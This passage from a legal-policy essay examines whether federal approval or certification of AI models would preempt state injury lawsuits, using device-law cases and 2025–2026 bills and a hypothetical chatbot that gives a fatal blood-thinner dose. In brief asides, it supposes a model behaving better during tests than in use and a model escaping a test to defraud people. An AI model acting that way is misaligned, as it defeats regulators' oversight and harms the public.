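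Their prediction seems somewhat less likely to hold after *Durnell*, in which seven justices found that similar text favored preemption and stressed that the agency had reviewed the product's safety. Makers of de novo devices can now cite that reasoning. Patients can respond that Kavanaugh relied just as much on Monsanto's duty to use the exact label the EPA had approved.

### One death, three statutes

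The preemption clause for medical devices has no counterpart for general-purpose AI models, so the effect of a new law would depend on how Congress wrote it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of his blood thinner to take after missing a dose. The chatbot recommends three times the safe amount, and he dies of a hemorrhage. His family sues the developer under state law, arguing that the model was defective and that careful training would have prevented the answer.

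If Congress told a federal agency to test each model before release, barred developers from releasing any version except the approved one, and copied the device clause, the family would probably lose. This is because the approved version would be a federal requirement for that model, and a state duty to train it differently would add to that requirement. The family could bring a parallel claim if the developer had released a version other than the approved one. It might also have an argument from *Bates* if the agency had tested the model only for help with weapons and cyberattacks, not for medical advice. The developer would reply that it could not lawfully change the model for any reason, and it is hard to say who would win.

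Suppose Congress keeps the clause but only requires the developer to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, and nobody approves the model. The family's claim should survive, because no federal rule governs how the developer trains the model. The case would resemble *Lohr*, where the federal rules were also too general to block the suit. If the family argued instead that the published safety plan should have said more, its claim would be weaker, because the state would be adding to a federal disclosure rule.

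In a third version, Congress requires approval but includes a savings clause that preserves common-law claims. The developer could no longer win on express preemption, but it could still argue conflict preemption under *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was injured in a crash in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag. The federal car-safety law has a savings clause for common-law liability, and the Court held that it kept her suit outside the law's preemption clause. Honda still won, 5 to 4, because a state duty to install airbags would have obstructed the Department of Transportation's plan to let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints and phase them in.

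The chatbot's developer would need to identify a similar federal plan, such as the agency approving several ways of handling medical questions because it wanted developers to try them all. Merely permitting the choice would probably not be enough. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over a lap belt even though federal rules let the carmaker choose between that and a lap-and-shoulder belt, because preserving the choice was not an important federal aim.

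Congress can also rewrite a savings clause later. Representative Brian Mast proposed this for cars in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida*. Under the current car-safety law, complying with a federal standard "does not exempt" a company from common-law liability. Mast's amendment would strike those words and make compliance exempt the company.

### The 2025 moratorium

By October 2026, Congress had considered several AI proposals that would displace some state law but had enacted none of them. The broadest was a ten-year moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. The moratorium would have suspended most state AI statutes without putting federal rules in their place.

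Its effect on injury suits is harder to judge. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned Senate Commerce Committee paper, warned that it would block them, even in cases of wrongful death. The paper argued that the Supreme Court had made clear that "regulating" includes common law and product liability claims, but it cited no Supreme Court decision, not even *Riegel*. It cited two lawsuits as examples of harm, but neither is an authority on what "regulating" covers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to a chatbot for weeks. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients' families accused an insurer of using AI to deny care.

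*Riegel* would not have settled the matter anyway, because it interpreted the word "requirement". *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) is a closer precedent, and it favors the family. In that case, the Court held that the phrase "a law or regulation" in the boat-safety statute covered statutes and agency rules but not common law.

Other parts of the moratorium favor the paper's reading. Its list of exceptions mentioned "civil liability", which suggests that the drafters expected the moratorium to apply to some lawsuits. One exception protected generally applicable laws, but only if the state treated AI like other systems with comparable functions. The paper objected that such systems rarely exist, since AI usually replaces a person. The drafters also joined the exceptions with "and", so a judge might have required a law to satisfy all of them, including the condition that its main purpose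 be to help companies deploy AI. Negligence law would fail that condition. The paper's warning about injury suits was therefore plausible but too confident.

### Proposals that would let more people sue

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective designs and missing warnings. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could provide stronger protections. Most state AI statutes and tort claims would survive, and the family in the example could also sue under federal law.

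Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would also let people sue developers over defective products. It would displace more state statutes, including those on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but leave common law in force. The family could sue under this law too, but the developer could still argue under *Geier* that a particular claim conflicted with a federal rule.

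### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's main duties for developers of the most advanced models include publishing safety information, reporting serious incidents and dealing with independent auditors. In return, the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years.

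In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) expected judges to apply that phrase by looking at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, the draft would displace California, New York and Illinois laws on catastrophic AI risks and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace state laws on chatbots and children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

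Tort claims look much safer, because the draft exempts generally applicable laws, and ordinary negligence and product liability law applies to every kind of product. A developer could borrow Scalia's argument that a general duty becomes a duty about a particular product once a judge applies it to that product, but Scalia was interpreting the words "with respect to", and the draft's word "specifically" makes his argument much harder to use. The draft also lacks anything like premarket approval. Bullock noted that a developer might not have to do anything meaningful even if an auditor found its safety measures inadequate. A state law that created a special right to sue over how developers train AI would be more likely to be preempted than the common law.

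In July the two representatives introduced one part of the draft as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that the new version would still displace state safeguards.

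The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* borrows from device regulation by defining acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the FDA weighs a device's benefits and risks. But a similar standard does not by itself create a *Riegel* defense. A developer would also need to show that it could not release or change the model without a binding federal decision, and that the preemption clause covered tort duties. Even then, a finding about catastrophic risk would have little bearing on a claim over a wrong dose of blood thinner.

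### The Senate draft of September 2026

The Senate negotiations of September 2026 came closer to the device model. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of advanced models it deemed unsafe. Developers could challenge a block in federal court. They would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. States would not be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

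The draft would probably have a narrower effect on state AI statutes than the Great American AI Act, because it would displace laws about particular risks, not laws about AI development in general. Its effect on tort claims would depend on wording that the negotiators had not published. A ban on state "requirements" would probably cover common-law duties, as in *Riegel*, but a ban on enforcing a state "law or regulation" might not.

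Preemption would also depend on how the government's power to block models worked. A developer would have a weak *Riegel* defense if the government had only chosen not to block its model, because that choice would not have required the developer to release the model in any particular form. The defense would be much stronger if developers had to wait for permission and then keep the model as approved.

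The federal duty of care could help victims of, say, an AI-assisted biological attack, who might argue that the state duty of reasonable care parallels it. *Durnell* limits that argument, because a patient or customer cannot avoid an agency's specific finding about a product by citing the general standard behind it. Preemption would be less of a threat to the family in the chatbot example, since a wrong dose is not a catastrophic risk of the kind the senators discussed.

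The bill's prospects were uncertain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still called the bill the most likely route to an AI safety law that year, but expected difficult negotiations. In October the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

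## Should federal approval or certification of AI replace state liability?

Many people want experts to approve AI models before release, but approval would not necessarily stop lawsuits. New drugs need federal approval, and patients can still sue their manufacturers. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for rules like those for aircraft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under his proposal, outside experts would test the most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block or reverse an unsafe release.

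Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, answers this question with a rule that explicitly draws on *Riegel*. Dean Ball's plan for private certification, the RISE Act in Congress and the first version of California's SB 813 only resemble *Riegel*, in that they offer developers legal protection in return for scrutiny or disclosure. They state that protection expressly, so judges would not have to decide whether a tort duty is a "requirement".

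### The case for one national judgment

The argument for a single national decision is strongest for the most advanced models, because a developer spends heavily to train one model and then sells much the same product in every state. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of past technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) conclude that model development would probably benefit from uniform rules and that federal agencies can attract the necessary experts more easily than states can. They are writing mainly about state regulation, so their reasoning extends to lawsuits only if one accepts Scalia's view that tort law works much like regulation.

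Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that if tort law governs AI development, judges and juries with no particular expertise will set the first real standards, in whichever cases happen to reach them. He adds that one bad ruling could set American companies back more than a month in their competition with China.

Ball also notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays victims from a compensation fund, and Ball's plan doesn't include one. The comparison therefore supports paying victims in some other way more than it supports ending their claims.

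### Ball's private certifiers

Ball is mainly concerned with customers who misuse AI. If a fraudster uses a model to rob pensioners, he thinks the victims should not be able to sue its developer, just as they could not sue the phone company if the fraudster had called them. He also finds it hard to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen, since intelligence is involved in almost everything people do. The phone company analogy is imperfect because a phone company has little influence over what its customers say, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse some requests.

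His plan works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may apply to a certifier, which checks whether it meets published standards for safety and security and audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer gets a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that others cause by misusing its models.
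4. The commission periodically audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licenses.
5. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The certifier can withdraw the protection if the developer stops meeting the standards.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a negligent certifier, and every developer it certified then loses protection.

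The last step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. Ball admits that it is a blunt instrument. The commission might hesitate to use it because it would expose careful developers to liability along with careless ones.

The safe harbor is narrower than the protection in *Riegel*. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people, and would have to obey consumer protection and civil rights statutes. The family of the man who died after a chatbot tripled his dose of blood thinner could probably sue too, because he asked an ordinary question. The developer might argue that taking medical advice from a chatbot is itself misuse.

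The review is also much lighter than premarket approval. The FDA examines a particular device and can keep it off the market, whereas a developer that failed Ball's certification, or never applied, could still sell its product. He suggests that a legislature could instead offer weaker protection, either by limiting the safe harbor to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in property damage, or by replacing it with a presumption of reasonable care that the victim could rebut.

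### The RISE Act: protection for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield for AI developers with a duty of disclosure. The shield would apply when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use AI in their work, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested, and a specification of how it is meant to behave. The developer would have to publish both before release and keep them up to date, and could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety.

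The official title of the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) begins "To establish immunity from civil liability". *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, denied that this was blanket immunity, saying professionals would stay responsible for their advice. Suppose a doctor had asked the chatbot about the blood thinner and passed on the wrong dose. The family could sue the doctor but probably not the developer. If the man had asked the chatbot himself, the immunity would not apply.

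No regulator would have to find the AI safe before the developer received this protection. Even 510(k) clearance involves more scrutiny, and it does not block ordinary design claims. The published documents might help a careful doctor, but they could not describe an error that the developer had not found. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

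### SB 813: from a shield to voluntary standards

California's SB 813 began as a broader version of Ball's plan. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow and which hoped to become a certifier. Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the defendant would have had a complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional. Ball's plan would not have protected developers who were reckless or grossly negligent.

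The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gave the example of a company that puts certified software in its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The committee also worried that certifiers would lower their standards to win customers, and noted that they would audit their own independence. Premarket approval has some of this problem too, because companies' fees help pay for the FDA's reviews, which the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) criticizes, though a manufacturer that dislikes the FDA's standards cannot apply to a rival agency.

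Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. The state's trial lawyers had argued that companies needed no special defense because they could already tell a court that they had followed a certifier's standards.

Legislators later dropped the presumption too. SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the official summary of the final version mentions no protection from lawsuits. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent organizations that assess AI risks. California may therefore test Ball's assumption that developers need a legal reward to accept outside scrutiny. The Senate committee had suggested that customers' trust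 might be reward enough.

### Does approval suit the most advanced models?

The argument for preemption depends on the quality of the approval process. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) discusses approval but not preemption. It defines approval as a process in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. This works for drugs because the product is a particular molecule and scientists know most of what can go wrong. For example, many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur.

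An AI model is harder to define than a drug or medical device. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that lets it do more. Either change may alter the risks, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product that needs its own approval. Evidence is also harder to combine than it is for a drug that thousands of patients take in the same form, because thousands of companies may use different versions of a model.

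Regulators may also know of some dangers without knowing how likely they are, and they may fail to imagine others. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not consider a large enough fall in house prices. And a model might behave better during a test than in use.

They leave open the possibility of approval, since testing may improve and regulators could detect the training of the largest models from the computing power it uses. They see approval and tort law as compatible because the two exist side by side in many industries. Uncertainty also makes lawsuits harder, because an injured person has to prove that the AI caused the harm.

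The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them. A regulator can test whether software finds disease in retinal photographs, but it cannot easily list everything that might go wrong with a model that people use for thousands of purposes. So if Congress copied *Riegel* for AI, it would have a better case for protecting specialized applications from state liability than for protecting general-purpose models.

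The AI Now Institute sees a major benefit in approval because it makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise have little reason to collect. But the institute finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. The institute adds that companies remain liable for harm after release. That is true of drugs, its main example, but *Riegel* bars most such claims over approved devices. A legislator who wants an "FDA for AI" would have to choose between the drug and device models.

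### Approved devices and changing models

FDA approval of a device counts as a federal requirement because the maker may sell the device only in the form the FDA approved. Makers generally have to submit changes to the FDA, and they change approved devices far less often than AI developers change their models. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers updated models about 50 times a year.

The developer's defense would depend largely on whether the agency must approve changes to the model. Suppose an agency approves a chatbot in January, and an update in February causes it to give a user a fatal answer about a blood thinner. If the law required approval for the update and the developer obtained it, the developer would have the same preemption defense as Medtronic. If the developer released the update without the required approval, the user's family could bring a parallel claim. If the law let developers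 update their models freely, the family could argue that no federal decision had required the February version, and would probably win that point. Congress would face an awkward choice, because requiring approval for updates would preserve the developer's defense but could delay fixes to a dangerous model.

The FDA has looked for a middle course with AI-enabled devices. At first it approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. In April 2023 it outlined what Sharkey describes as a way to approve changes in advance. The maker submits a plan describing the future changes, how it will make them, and their risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

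This could work well for software that reads medical scans, whose maker may know that it will retrain the software on more images. It would be much harder for a chatbot whose next update might affect its answers on almost any subject. A patient injured by a later version could also argue that the FDA had reviewed only the plan, not the version that caused the injury.

People can also find new uses for a model that has not changed. Devices have this problem too, as when Charles Riegel's doctor used the catheter in a type of artery that the label warned against. But the catheter's label specified a use that the FDA could evaluate. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific claims that a regulator could test.

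Ball would handle constant model updates by overseeing the company instead of the model. An annual audit could examine how a developer tests its updates, which seems more practical than approving each one. But this makes his plan less like *Riegel* and more like *Lohr*, where the federal rules were too general to displace state law. Certification that a company is well run is weak evidence that a particular model gives safe advice on blood thinners. Congress could still grant immunity based on that certification, but it could not claim that experts had already weighed the model's benefits against its risks.

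### Sharkey: preempt only what the agency reviewed

Sharkey proposes that FDA approval should preempt only claims over risks the agency has already weighed. A judge would examine the agency's review, with its input, to decide whether the FDA had considered the risk at issue. A patient with evidence of a risk the FDA had not considered could still sue. Most claims should survive where the FDA's review is light, as she thinks it is becoming for AI that changes after release.

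The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* presents this rule as building on *Riegel*. The rule also narrows *Riegel*, because Scalia treated the whole approved design as a federal requirement, whether or not the FDA had foreseen a particular danger. *Durnell* partly supports Sharkey's approach. Kavanaugh distinguished questions the EPA had reviewed from those it had not, much as she does, but he left it to the agency to consider new evidence about an approved label.

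Her main argument is that lawsuits bring out information that regulators lack. She gives the example of hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. When companies began using it, nobody knew enough about the danger to groundwater to write ideal rules. She argues that in such a period, injured people who sue can reveal risks and show which precautions work, and regulators can later turn the best precautions into general rules.

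The rule would also encourage companies to report problems. A company that took new evidence to the agency could gain protection once the agency had considered it, while one that hid the evidence would remain open to lawsuits.

Lawsuits are an unreliable source of information, however. Ball notes that the vast majority end in dismissal or settlement, so courts rarely establish what happened. Plaintiffs may still obtain internal documents during a lawsuit, but a settlement can keep them secret. Sharkey also expects help from insurers, which can collect risk information from many companies and advise them on safety. The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-disease software, already carries malpractice insurance and covers doctors who use the product.

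### A danger found after release

Suppose an agency tests a chatbot's medical advice and approves it because, although it sometimes gets doses wrong, it helps many more people than it harms. Under Sharkey's rule, a family cannot sue just by arguing that the agency should have been stricter. Later, the developer discovers that a certain way of asking about a missed dose makes the chatbot triple the recommended amount. If the developer keeps quiet and a man dies as a result, his family can sue, because the agency never considered that evidence.

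If the developer reports the problem and the agency decides to leave the chatbot on the market with a warning, the family of a later victim probably cannot sue over that decision. The case is harder if the victim dies after the report but before the decision. Sharkey's rule seems to allow a lawsuit then, because the agency has not yet considered the evidence, even though the developer reported the problem as the rule encourages.

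The parties would often disagree about what the agency had considered. The developer would say the agency had reviewed dosing errors, and the family would answer that it had never reviewed this one. The family might also need to see the agency's file, which the Sprint Fidelis patients could not see.

A compliance defense would reduce the importance of this dispute. The developer could tell the jury that the agency had tested and approved the chatbot, and the jury would decide how much that mattered. If the agency had never looked at dosing, the approval should carry little weight, and the family could sue under either approach. The two approaches differ most when the agency examined a risk and misjudged it. In that case, the family would get nothing under Sharkey's rule but would have a chance of compensation under a compliance defense. A compliance defense would also expose the developer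 to the cost of a trial and the risk that juries in different states would disagree.

Sharkey's rule is reasonable for a specialized medical device that the FDA has examined closely. For a general-purpose model, a compliance defense looks safer until regulators have better tests, because the family would not have to bear the losses from the agency's mistakes. The presumption California considered would have had a similar effect, since contrary evidence could overcome it.

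### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempts state law, it usually puts a federal rule in its place. It also rarely takes over a whole area of policy. When many states proposed their own food labels in the late 1980s, Congress responded with national nutrition labels. After Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred such state rules and substituted a much weaker federal one. Airlines are a partial exception, because in 1978 Congress reduced federal regulation while forbidding states to regulate fares and routes.

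The 1976 device law is one of their examples of Congress turning to federal expertise, and it partly supports their finding. The statute displaced state requirements and expanded the FDA's powers to replace the states' regulation of devices, but it did not replace the compensation that patients lost. The RISE Act would also leave injured people uncompensated if the professional had not been careless, and Ball's plan would do so if the person who misused the AI could not pay.

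The study, published in September 2025, also found little need for broad preemption at that time. Most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 dealt with narrow matters such as sexual images and political advertising. States have since gone further. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring annual outside audits of the largest developers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Such laws strengthen the case for a single federal standard for model development, but not for ending ordinary negligence claims, which long predate AI.

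Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn that preemption may not speed up AI development as some companies hope, because a single national regulator can become a bottleneck. Critics already accuse the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation more than safety requires.
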